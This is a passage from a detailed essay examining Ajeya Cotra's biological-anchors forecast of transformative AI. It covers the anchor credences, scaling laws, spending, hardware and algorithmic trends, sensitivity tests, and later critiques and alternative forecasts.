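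However, the two estimates assume different amounts of data. The first uses the formula, which gives about 22 examples per weight for a network of that size, while the second assumes one example per weight. Using the formula for both raises the second estimate to about $77 million, roughly a third of the first. That makes the lack of such a network in 2020 much weaker evidence against the genome anchor than Cotra suggests.

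### Combining the anchors

| Anchor | How the requirement is set | Median (FLOP) | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one upbringing, multiplied by an allowance | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Formula, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, with one weight per byte of DNA and feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Formula, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
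| Long horizon | Formula, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

Cotra's credences are judgements, and she made several of them for groups of anchors. She first put a 90% chance on the compute implied by the evolution anchor, or less, being enough. She then put an 80% chance on the same claim for the long-horizon anchor, although she could see how someone might say a third. She gave the three anchors requiring the least compute 35% between them, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute used in training. She considered the medium-horizon anchor the most likely single hypothesis and gave it 30%. That left 15% for the long-horizon anchor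 and 10% for the evolution anchor.

Each anchor is a whole probability distribution, and Cotra combines them by taking a weighted sum. For any amount of computation *x*, the chance that *x* is enough is

0.05 × L(*x*) + 0.20 × S(*x*) + 0.10 × G(*x*) + 0.30 × M(*x*) + 0.15 × N(*x*) + 0.10 × E(*x*)

where each letter stands for the chance that *x* would be enough if that anchor were right: L for lifetime, S, M and N for the short, medium and long horizons, G for genome and E for evolution. The weights add up to 0.9, so the total can never exceed 90%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case her model assumes no transformative AI this century.

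Before combining the distributions, Cotra applied the efficient-markets cut to the other anchors as well as the lifetime one. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% of each of the others.

The combined median is close to the medium-horizon anchor's, because the three anchors that require less compute have 35% of the credence and the medium horizon brings the total to 65%. A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at Epoch AI, recalled the combined median as about 10³⁵ FLOP. The individual anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude. Better measurements of the brain's computation would not help to choose between the three horizons, since all three use the same figure for it.

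### What later scaling laws change

Cotra's value of 0.8 for *a* means that data should grow more slowly than the size of the network. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and found that the two should grow at the same rate, which makes *a* equal to 1. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights and a quarter of the data, and outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

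Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, and this ratio became the standard rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts GPT-3 and Gopher at one or two. If each token counts as one example, Cotra's constants imply 20 tokens per weight for a network with about 4 billion weights, 10 for one the size of GPT-3, and 2 for her transformative model. The Chinchilla rule therefore multiplies the transformative model's data by about nine and raises its training requirement by one order of magnitude. It also makes the requirement grow as F², so Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for F becomes a range of eight for the training requirement.

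Later checks mostly support the rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that other teams have replicated the finding that data and weights should grow together, although one found that models need fewer tokens per weight with higher-quality data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the published sizes of the Chinchilla test models were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the best ratio of tokens to weights stayed near 20 whichever sizes were used. In tests with deliberate errors, those that affected small and large models differently could make the best ratio rise or fall with scale. This kind of error matters most to a forecaster, because Cotra's transformative model has almost 20,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the original experiments.

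The rule also covers only how to reach a given quality of prediction with the least training computation. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, developers now often train small models on far more data than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. The rule is therefore a poor description of what companies do, but it is still relevant to forecasting the minimum computation needed.

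The exponent is less certain outside language. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton and colleagues (2023) used trial and error to train networks of many sizes to play video games and recognise handwritten digits. They measured how the best network size grows with computation, and their results imply values of *a* between about 0.25 and 1.5. They do not take the exact values literally, because some of their larger networks had not trained for long enough, and they think careful measurements might give 1 everywhere.

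A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* estimated in their head that exponents from 0.3 to 1.6 would require anywhere from 10⁷ to 10²⁴ examples. This exaggerates the problem, because changing the exponent *a* without changing K makes the formula wrong for networks that have already been trained. If the formula has to remain correct at 4 billion weights, the same range of exponents changes the data requirement for a brain-sized network by about six orders of magnitude instead of seventeen. According to the review, the true exponent is more likely than not to be 1, and H is the greater concern.

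### Learning from short examples

Hilton and colleagues also tested whether the amount of data grows in proportion to the horizon. They used a game in which the network identifies a series of handwritten digits, one at a time. They varied how far ahead the training method looked for rewards, from 1 step to 256, without changing the task. The number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Lengthening a short horizon therefore requires less additional data than Cotra's formula implies, and the total becomes proportional to the horizon only once the proportional part is much larger than the fixed part. The researchers did not know whether any realistic tasks have horizons that long.

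In *the effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a discussion of these results, a commenter explains that they point to a lower training requirement than simple proportionality would. But the experiment didn't account for how rare rewards are in long tasks, where a network may have to explore for a long time before it finds one. Including that could push the requirement back up. The number of examples needed also varied greatly between tasks. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits, even with the digit game's horizon at a single step.

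Current language model training provides more direct evidence for short horizons. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text and gets feedback on every token. Later stages reward it for whole answers or completed tasks, so feedback takes longer, but they can build on what the model already knows. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that using a task's full length in the formula will overestimate the computation needed, and that forecasters should perhaps lean towards shorter horizons.

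How much computation pretraining saves depends on how many long examples the later stages need. Cotra's transformative model would train on 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each lasted one second, adding 20 million examples of a year each would double the computation. Pretraining therefore makes a short average horizon possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Pretraining also allows a rough test of the short-horizon figure. Under the current rule of 20 tokens per weight, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ weights would train on 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A person reads about three tokens a second, so this is 2 × 10¹⁵ subjective seconds. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the total is 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, about twice Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹. The agreement is partly luck, since her figure assumes fewer examples that each last longer, but pretraining a brain-sized language model under this rule would still take about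 as much compute as she expected for a short horizon.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review instead concludes that the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, is "ruled out", because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds but are not yet transformative. It adds that these systems were then moving from tasks that take hours towards tasks that take a day, according to measurements by the evaluator METR. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon measures the delay before a model gets feedback during training. A model that learns mostly from single tokens and then completes tasks lasting hours is evidence that short-horizon training carries over to longer work. The short-horizon anchor would be ruled out only if a model trained with the equivalent of roughly 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms was not transformative.

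The review is more persuasive about the long end of the range. Most human projects that take years can be divided into shorter pieces, and employees who stay at a company for less than a year still do useful work. If a model can learn those shorter pieces separately, developers have little reason to train it on examples that last for years, and the 15% Cotra gave to the long-horizon anchor looks too high.

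## Turning a training requirement into a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run requiring 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly the middle of Cotra's combined distribution, would have cost $10¹⁸. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford it by forecasting the budget for the largest training run, the amount of computation a dollar would buy, and the reduction in required computation from better algorithms.

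She spent much less effort on these forecasts than on the requirement. As Rohin Shah explains in his summary of the report for the Alignment Newsletter, she used a probability distribution for the requirement but a single number for the affordable computation in each year. The chance that a developer can afford to train a transformative model by a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's number.

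### Spending on the largest training run

AlphaStar's $1 million training run was the most expensive in any published paper, and Cotra guessed that companies had already spent two to eight times as much on unpublished ones. She expected a $1 billion run by 2025, which would mean doubling the budget about every six months. She reasoned that spending had recently been growing at about that pace and that companies such as Google had the money to continue. Hadshar quotes this reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with predictions from a forecasting tournament.

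For the years after 2025, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it expected to train a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and she thought a large technology company, worth close to $1 trillion, might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion. A project could spend hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040, but some of that would go to salaries, data and smaller experiments. Cotra estimated that the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, compared with 10 to 100 times in 2020. She settled on $100 billion for the final run. Spending would have to double every 2.3 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, while Hadshar lists 2.5.

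Cotra also capped the cost of a single run at 1% of the annual GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. She based the cap on two American government projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. Transformative AI would probably be worth more than either, so she allowed 1% of GDP a year for five years. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final run, that leaves 1% of one year's GDP for the run.

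Relative to the economy, this allows a project almost three times as expensive as the Manhattan Project and 40% more expensive than Apollo. In a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander thought 1% sounded "really high" and tried 0.1% instead.

### Computation per dollar

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until a dollar bought about two million times as much computation as in 2020. At a constant rate, that increase would take 52 years.

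Prices had recently been halving more slowly, about every 3 to 4 years, which she thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change in the type of hardware. She also expected chips specialised for deep learning to bring a one-time sixfold improvement within five to ten years, with a factor of about three from moving data more efficiently and a factor of two from storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. Further ahead, she was counting on improvements that nobody could yet describe in detail, such as computing with light.

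Cotra called her hardware price forecasts the numbers in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. She found them most plausible up to about 2040. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that it is too optimistic to expect the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years for another fifty years. If the price halved every 3.5 years from 2025 instead, a dollar would buy about a seventh as much computation in 2050 as Cotra assumed.

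### Algorithmic progress

Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other factor. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and across all of them the computation needed halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also reported that, on fixed hardware, the time commercial optimisation software took to solve a standard set of problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years. Christiano told Cotra that an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

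Cotra lengthened these to between 2 and 3.5 years. Researchers can test directly whether a change reduces the compute needed to train an image classifier, but they can't do that for a transformative model, because none exists. Reducing the compute needed for a transformative model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra saw "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment, and said some readers would think it more reasonable to shorten the times instead.

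She also limited the total improvement, with a separate rate and limit for each anchor. She reasoned that if the requirement was already low in 2020, algorithms must have been fairly efficient, with less room to improve. Under the short-horizon anchor, the median requirement halves every 3 years and falls from 10³¹ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁹ by 2100. Under the long-horizon anchor, it halves every 2 years and falls from 10³⁸ to 10³⁴. The gap between the two medians therefore shrinks from 7 orders of magnitude to 4.5, which makes the date less sensitive to horizon length than it would be if the gap stayed at its 2020 size.

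### Dividing the gap by the growth rate

Halving the requirement has the same effect on the date as doubling the computation that a developer can buy. A forecaster can therefore combine all three trends into growth in effective compute. Because the three multiply together, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude. A quantity that doubles every *D* years grows by 0.30 ÷ *D* orders of magnitude a year, since the logarithm of 2 is 0.30. Between 2025 and 2040, with algorithms improving at the faster of Cotra's rates, her assumptions give:

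- spending: 0.30 ÷ 2 = 0.15
- computation per dollar: 0.30 ÷ 2.5 = 0.12
- algorithms: 0.30 ÷ 2 = 0.15

The total is 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, which means that effective compute grows about 2.6-fold each year.

Let *G* be the gap between the training requirement and the affordable computation, in orders of magnitude, and let *g* be the yearly growth of effective compute. If *g* stays constant, the wait in years is

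*T* = *G* ÷ *g*

Astral Codex Ten accordingly describes the last step of Cotra's forecast as "simple division". The formula also shows how an error in either input changes the date:

- Raising the requirement by one order of magnitude adds 1/*g* years, however large the gap already is.
- Changing *g* by a small percentage changes the wait by about the same percentage in the opposite direction. If growth is 10% faster, the wait is 9% shorter.

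A large overestimate of *g* changes the wait more than an equally large underestimate. If growth is 50% slower than expected, the wait doubles, but if it is 50% faster, the wait shortens by only a third.

The largest training runs of 2020 used a little over 10²³ FLOP, about 12 orders of magnitude less than the middle of Cotra's distribution. The table shows how long a gap of that size would take to close at three constant growth rates.

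| Yearly growth of effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Wait for a gap of 12 | Added by one more order of magnitude | Added by seven more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 12 years | 1 year | 7 years |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 22 years | 1.8 years | 13 years |
| 1.8-fold | 0.25 | 48 years | 4 years | 28 years |

Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and that Epoch AI later measured 10.7-fold. The 3.6-fold figure happens to equal Epoch AI's measurement of growth in physical compute, which excludes algorithmic progress. It is also a rough average, because Cotra's assumptions imply growth of about 7.5-fold a year until 2025 and 2.6-fold a year for the next 15 years.

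An error of seven orders of magnitude, the gap between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians, adds 28 years at the slowest growth rate in the table but only 7 at the fastest. Uncertainty about biology therefore shifts the forecast date by decades only if effective compute grows slowly.

Errors in the growth rate can shift the forecast date as much as very large errors in the requirement. For a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, raising growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year shortens the wait by ten years. At 3.6-fold growth, the requirement would have to be about 300,000 times lower to shorten the wait as much. Even a 10% error in *g* shifts the date about as much as a fifteenfold error in the requirement.

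### When spending reaches the ceiling

Growth in Cotra's model slows over time, mainly because budgets cannot keep doubling. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows by 3% a year, a budget that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches 1% of GDP in about 2042. After that, the budget can grow only as fast as the economy, by 0.013 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.15. Depending on how fast algorithms improve, total growth falls to between 0.23 and 0.28 orders of magnitude a year, close to the slowest rate in the table above. Once algorithms also reach their limit, total growth falls to 0.13, and each further order of magnitude takes seven and a half years.

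The next table combines these trends with the algorithmic assumptions for the medium-horizon anchor, in which the requirement halves every two years until it has fallen by a factor of a thousand.

| Year | Largest training budget | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6-fold | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 32-fold | 3 × 10²⁹ |
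| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000-fold | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1,000-fold | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| 2060 | $690 billion | 7 × 10²¹ | 1,000-fold | 5 × 10³⁶ |

Effective compute grows by more than four orders of magnitude in the 2030s but by little more than one in the 2050s. It passes 10³⁵ FLOP in about 2048, four years before Cotra's median date. Growth starts to slow earlier in Cotra's forecast because its curves bend gradually as they approach their limits, which probably explains much of the difference.

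Removing the spending ceiling changes the date more when the training requirement is larger. For 10³⁵ FLOP, removing it would bring the date forward only from 2048 to 2045, while lowering it to Alexander's 0.1% of GDP would push the date back to 2055. For 10³⁸ FLOP, removing it would bring the date forward from 2070 to 2056. But the training run would then cost $46 trillion, about three quarters of US GDP that year, so a forecast that extends this far needs some limit on spending.

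The slowdown could also come much sooner. *Slowdown After 2028* describes physical compute growing 3.55-fold a year, enough for a 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028. Once funding stops rising, compute grows only as fast as computation per dollar improves, which the paper estimates at 1.4-fold a year. The next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050. On the earlier trend, a training system would cost $770 billion by 2030, which *Slowdown After 2028* describes as unlikely unless AI has become capable enough by then to justify the expense. The amount investors will pay therefore depends on how well previous models worked, whereas Cotra's spending ceiling is the same share of GDP regardless of what AI can do.

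In Epoch AI's projection of the largest training runs, growth in physical compute also slows, from 0.55 orders of magnitude a year in the late 2020s to 0.28 in the 2040s. The projection reaches about 10³⁵ FLOP in 2050, almost a thousand times as much physical compute as Cotra's assumptions give for that year. Its range for 2050 runs from 10³¹·⁸ to 10³⁸·⁹ FLOP, which is as wide as the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors. The uncertainty about what developers can afford by mid-century may therefore be as large as the uncertainty about what they need. Cotra's distribution of dates leaves out the uncertainty about what they can afford, because she used a single number for affordable computation in each year.

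### Why the late tail is so long

If compute grows at a constant rate, each order of magnitude takes the same number of years, so a distribution of requirements that is symmetrical in orders of magnitude produces a symmetrical distribution of dates. If growth slows, the later orders of magnitude take longer, which stretches the late half of the distribution.

Under the same growth assumptions, a requirement of 10³² FLOP, three orders of magnitude below the middle value, becomes affordable in 2036, 12 years before the middle value does, while a requirement of 10³⁸, three orders above it, becomes affordable in 2070, 22 years after. Soon after 2070, computation per dollar reaches Cotra's limit, and affordable computation then grows only as fast as the economy. At 3% a year, the economy takes 78 years to grow tenfold, so a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP would not become affordable until the 2120s.

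Cotra's results follow the same pattern. According to Epoch AI, her model gives a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability rises by about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by about 0.6 a year after that. Slower growth in compute explains only part of the long tail. Cotra also assigns a 10% probability to a training requirement above all the anchors, which would make the 90th percentile very late even if growth never slowed.

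The tail is also probably too long, for reasons Alignment Newsletter lists. The model assumes each trend eventually stops improving, but progress is more likely to continue at a slower rate. Researchers would also have decades to find a cheaper route to transformative AI than training one enormous model. Both points apply mainly to the second half of the century, when the forecast depends most on the hardware price projections in which Cotra had the least confidence.

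## Finding which parameters move the date

A sensitivity analysis measures how far a model's result moves when its inputs change. Cotra published her spreadsheet and invited readers to enter their own numbers. Several did, but most changed many inputs at once, so their results do not show which change mattered.

A simplified version of her model can separate the effects. It keeps the medians and credences of her six anchors and the growth assumptions behind her affordability forecast. Around each anchor's median it places a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.7 orders of magnitude. That width assumes a standard deviation of two orders in the brain's speed, which the training formula multiplies by 1.8, and adds 0.87 for the range of horizons within a single anchor:

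√((1.8 × 2)² + 0.87²) ≈ 3.7

The limits on algorithmic progress range from tenfold for the lifetime anchor to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor. This version gives a median of 2050, while Cotra's full model gives about a 46% chance by that year. Its early probabilities are too high, with a 25% chance by 2036 compared with her 18%, partly because it leaves out most of her efficient-markets reduction. Its estimates of how much each parameter changes the forecast are therefore more reliable than the forecast itself.

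### How the tests work

The simplest test is to change one parameter, hold the others fixed and record the new date, but this misses interactions between parameters. In the simplified model, halving the compute needed for a given result every 1.5 years, which is faster than any of Cotra's rates, moves the median date by less than a year because algorithms just reach their limit sooner. Removing the limit while keeping Cotra's rates makes the median four years earlier. Making both changes makes it nine years earlier, so about five of those years come from the interaction between them.

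Another method varies all the parameters at once. The forecaster gives each parameter a probability distribution, draws a value from each at random, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting spread of dates includes the effects of interactions between parameters. But it is right only if the draws reflect any correlations between the parameters, which can widen or narrow the spread, as they do in Carlsmith's brain estimate.

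Even the direction of the link between hardware progress and algorithmic progress is unclear. Slower chip progress would put more pressure on researchers to find efficient algorithms. But *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that it would also leave them with less computation for testing new ideas, which may be one of the main limits on algorithmic progress.

A forecaster can then work out how much of the spread comes from each parameter. The usual measure of spread is variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the variances of independent errors add. In the simplified model, the medians of the six anchors have a variance of 11.9 around their weighted average, and the spread within each anchor adds 13.7. The choice of anchor accounts for a little under half of the uncertainty in the training requirement, and nearly all the rest comes from the brain's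 speed. These shares depend on the assumed widths. If Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a 90% interval, the standard deviation of the brain's speed falls from two orders of magnitude to 1.2, and its share of the variance falls from about half to just over a quarter.

A parameter with a single fixed value has no variance, so this method attributes none of the uncertainty to it. The method would attribute all of the uncertainty in Cotra's original model to the training requirement and none to chip prices, budgets or algorithms, which she had studied least.

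None of these methods can detect an error in the model's structure. For example, if AI starts to speed up AI research and the model has no term for that, changing its parameters can't represent that effect, although a faster growth rate might approximate it for a while.

### Cotra's aggressive and conservative versions

Cotra ran her own test by choosing a more aggressive and a more conservative set of inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* collects the results:

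| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The conservative median is 40 years later than her best guess, while the aggressive one is only ten years earlier, partly because growth in affordable compute slows after about 2040. The chance by 2036 varies more than twentyfold across the three estimates. For someone planning the next fifteen years, the rise in that chance from 18% to 45% under the aggressive estimate is much more informative than the ten-year shift in the median.

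Cotra thought that any probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 2% to 45% could be defended. She did not say how likely this range was to contain the truth, and a commenter on the red-teaming exercise warned against treating it as a confidence interval. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* also places the conservative median at 2100, not 2090. It objects to Karnofsky's statement that every way of running the analysis points to transformative AI this century. With a median of 2100, that statement would be true "by the slimmest of margins".

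### Other forecasters' inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute changed only the affordability half of Cotra's model and kept her training requirement. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Three questions resembled inputs to the model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar and the institute then put the median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet.

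| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that the necessary compute is affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The simplified model gives nearly the same results, 19% and 2087.

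Hadshar identifies the growth of spending as the largest cause, and simple arithmetic supports this. A $35 million budget that doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra's assumptions allow about $510 billion. Of this 3.2 order-of-magnitude gap, 1.5 orders come from the lower starting budget and the rest from slower growth. The superforecasters' prices add roughly another 0.8 orders. Their faster algorithmic progress offsets very little of the gap, since Cotra's limits still apply. Slowing algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7, to allow for transformative AI being a harder target than image classification, hardly changed the institute's results either.

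The participants' questions differed slightly from Cotra's. Participants forecast the retail price of a chip, while she allowed for bulk discounts and designs specialised for machine learning. Many started from current spending and applied a modest multiplier, whereas she asked how much a company could raise if it expected to build something transformative. By July 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run to date exceeded the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. The substitution is good evidence that the model is highly sensitive to spending, but weak evidence for a date of 2090.

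The institute also tried more extreme inputs, using the superforecasters' 5th or 95th percentile for every question. Choosing whichever percentile favoured early AI gave a 32% chance by 2050 and a median of about 2065. The opposite choices gave 7% and a median after 2100. Hadshar treats this range as equivalent to a 90% interval, but the chance of three independent inputs all falling in their most favourable 5% is only 1 in 8,000. The interval is therefore too wide unless errors in the three inputs tend to shift the date in the same direction.

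The superforecasters also disagree with Cotra about something more basic than the inputs. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. Most of that gap must come from her training requirement or from the step from affording the compute to transforming the economy, and substituting growth rates cannot show which.

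### Letting AI speed up research

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) changed the structure of the model. Like Cotra, Davidson starts with the compute that would have been enough to train the target system using 2020 algorithms. His target is AI that could readily do essentially all cognitive tasks, and he asks how long it would take to get there from AI that could do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020.

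In Cotra's model, research continues on a preset course until somebody can afford the training run. In Davidson's, partly capable systems take over some of the work of improving AI, and the more capable systems that result take over more, so the growth rate of effective compute rises as the gap closes. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so this feedback would already be strong by the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work. But he gave only about a 30% chance that going from 20% to 100% automation of AI research would take less than three years.

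According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's own summary, gives his median training requirement as 10³⁶ FLOP, about ten times the middle of Cotra's distribution. A higher requirement alone would have made the date later, so the feedback may account for more than ten years.

The extra realism requires many more guesses. Davidson's model has sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones. This reminded one reader of Astral Codex Ten (2023) of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying a string of uncertain factors. Another objected that the result depends on how easily AI can substitute for human researchers, and that there was no empirical evidence on this. If human work remains essential at even a few stages, faster progress at the others will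 help much less.

Cotra's 2022 update to 2040 already allowed for some of the feedback in Davidson's estimate, so subtracting his ten years from 2040 would count that part twice.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, described in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, estimates the training requirement from scaling laws instead of biological anchors. With its default inputs, the median is 2036 and the chance by 2050 is 70%. That median is fourteen years earlier than Cotra's, but Epoch AI also used newer data on the other trends, so the difference is weak evidence of how the anchors affect the date.

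### Two criticisms of the growth assumptions

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for price trends and algorithmic progress. He wanted distributions that could change over time. He also changed several central values. His best guess was that the compute needed would halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and that a transformative model would use about a third as much computation as the brain, instead of ten times as much. He cut the credence on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% and on the genome anchor from 10% to 1%.

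| | 10th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | Before 2025 | 2032 | 2038 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | 2025 | 2036 | 2052 |
| Hobbhahn, overall view | 2028 | 2041 | 2058 |
| Cotra (2020) | 2032 | 2052 | 2085 |

His overall forecast is later and more spread out than his best guess because he manually added an allowance for wars, pandemics and other factors outside the model.

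The simplified model also gives 2036 with Hobbhahn's best-guess inputs, so it can be used to find the source of the change. Lowering the transformative model's computation alone moves the median from 2050 to 2039. Faster algorithmic progress has almost no effect on the median while Cotra's limits remain. Hobbhahn's earlier date rested mainly on a lower training requirement, although Astral Codex Ten is right that he foresaw faster algorithmic progress than Cotra expected.

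The complaint about fixed values, which *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* also makes, is right in principle, but replacing them with distributions would have changed the early forecast less than either critic suggests. If affordable compute in 2030 had a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30, the chance by 2030 in the simplified model would rise from 13% to 14%. A standard deviation of three orders would raise the chance to 16%. The training requirement was already so uncertain that an independent error widens the total only slightly. A reader of *A comment* correctly observed that added uncertainty thickens the early tail as well as the late one, but the effect is small at these widths.

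Distributions would have been more useful for finding out which trends deserved research. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. For that to happen, someone would have had to give algorithmic progress a wide enough range and loosen the limits. Otherwise, it would have seemed hardly to matter.

The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model's forecast depended mostly on one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper for decades. When Nostalgebraist removed all hardware improvement, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 fell from 78% to 34%. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and can still be useful if we accept them. But the assumption about computation is less safe than the one about meteors. A meteor strike is very unlikely,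 whereas for about a decade before Cotra wrote, the price of computation had been falling more slowly than she assumed.

Still, removing all hardware progress takes away more than six orders of magnitude, and its effect depends on the date. In the simplified model, holding prices at their 2020 level lowers the probability of arrival by 2100 from 73% to 27%, but the probability by 2036 only from 25% to 14%. Nostalgebraist was right that the high probability for this century depends on hardware, but the early part of the forecast depends more on how much compute is required.

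Nostalgebraist also doubted the forecast for algorithms, mostly in passing, because little research supported it. The complaint was that "she spent time on the wrong things". Astral Codex Ten considers this the more accurate of the two points because of how the forecast later went wrong.

### Keeping only the middle anchor

Astral Codex Ten claims that the other anchors hardly matter. By its account, the highest and lowest cancel out, and a model with only the medium-horizon anchor would give nearly the same estimates. This is surprising when the anchors' medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Used alone, they give very different median dates in the simplified model:

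- Lifetime: 2028
- Short horizon: 2036
- Genome: 2044
- Medium horizon: 2044
- Long horizon: 2063
- Evolution: after 2100

The claim nevertheless holds fairly well for the combined median. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor moves it from 2050 to 2044. Four of those six years come from dropping the 10% credence that no anchor is high enough, and the other two come from dropping the other five anchors. The weighted average of all six medians, taken on a log scale, is about 3.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP, close to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴.

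That balance depends on Cotra's credences, and a one-sided change to them would upset it. Dropping the lifetime and short-horizon anchors moves the median to 2059, while dropping the long-horizon and evolution anchors and the 10% reserve moves it to 2040. Two forecasters who agree on the medium-horizon anchor could therefore disagree by almost twenty years, depending on which of the others they reject.

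Using the medium-horizon anchor alone also lowers the chance by 2030 from 13% to 9%, because it excludes the two anchors that allow very early dates. The chance by 2100 rises from 73% to 87%, and the chance by 2036 coincidentally stays at 25%.

Astral Codex Ten's other reason, that differences between horizons matter little when the total gap is twelve orders of magnitude, is weaker. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by seven orders, more than half of that gap, and the difference seems unimportant only after the horizons are averaged.

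### Ranking the parameters

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the simplified model, from a baseline median of 2050 and a 25% chance by 2036. Rows are ordered from the largest change in the median to the smallest.

| Parameter | Change | New median | New chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's speed | 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵ | 2037 or 2072 | 48% or 9% |
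| Horizon length | All the credence on the three horizon anchors goes to the short one or to the long one | 2040 or 2065 | 40% or 10% |
| Spending | The superforecasters' budget and growth rate | 2070 | 11% |
| Price of computation | Halves every 4.1 years instead of 2.5, from 2025 | 2063 | 22% |
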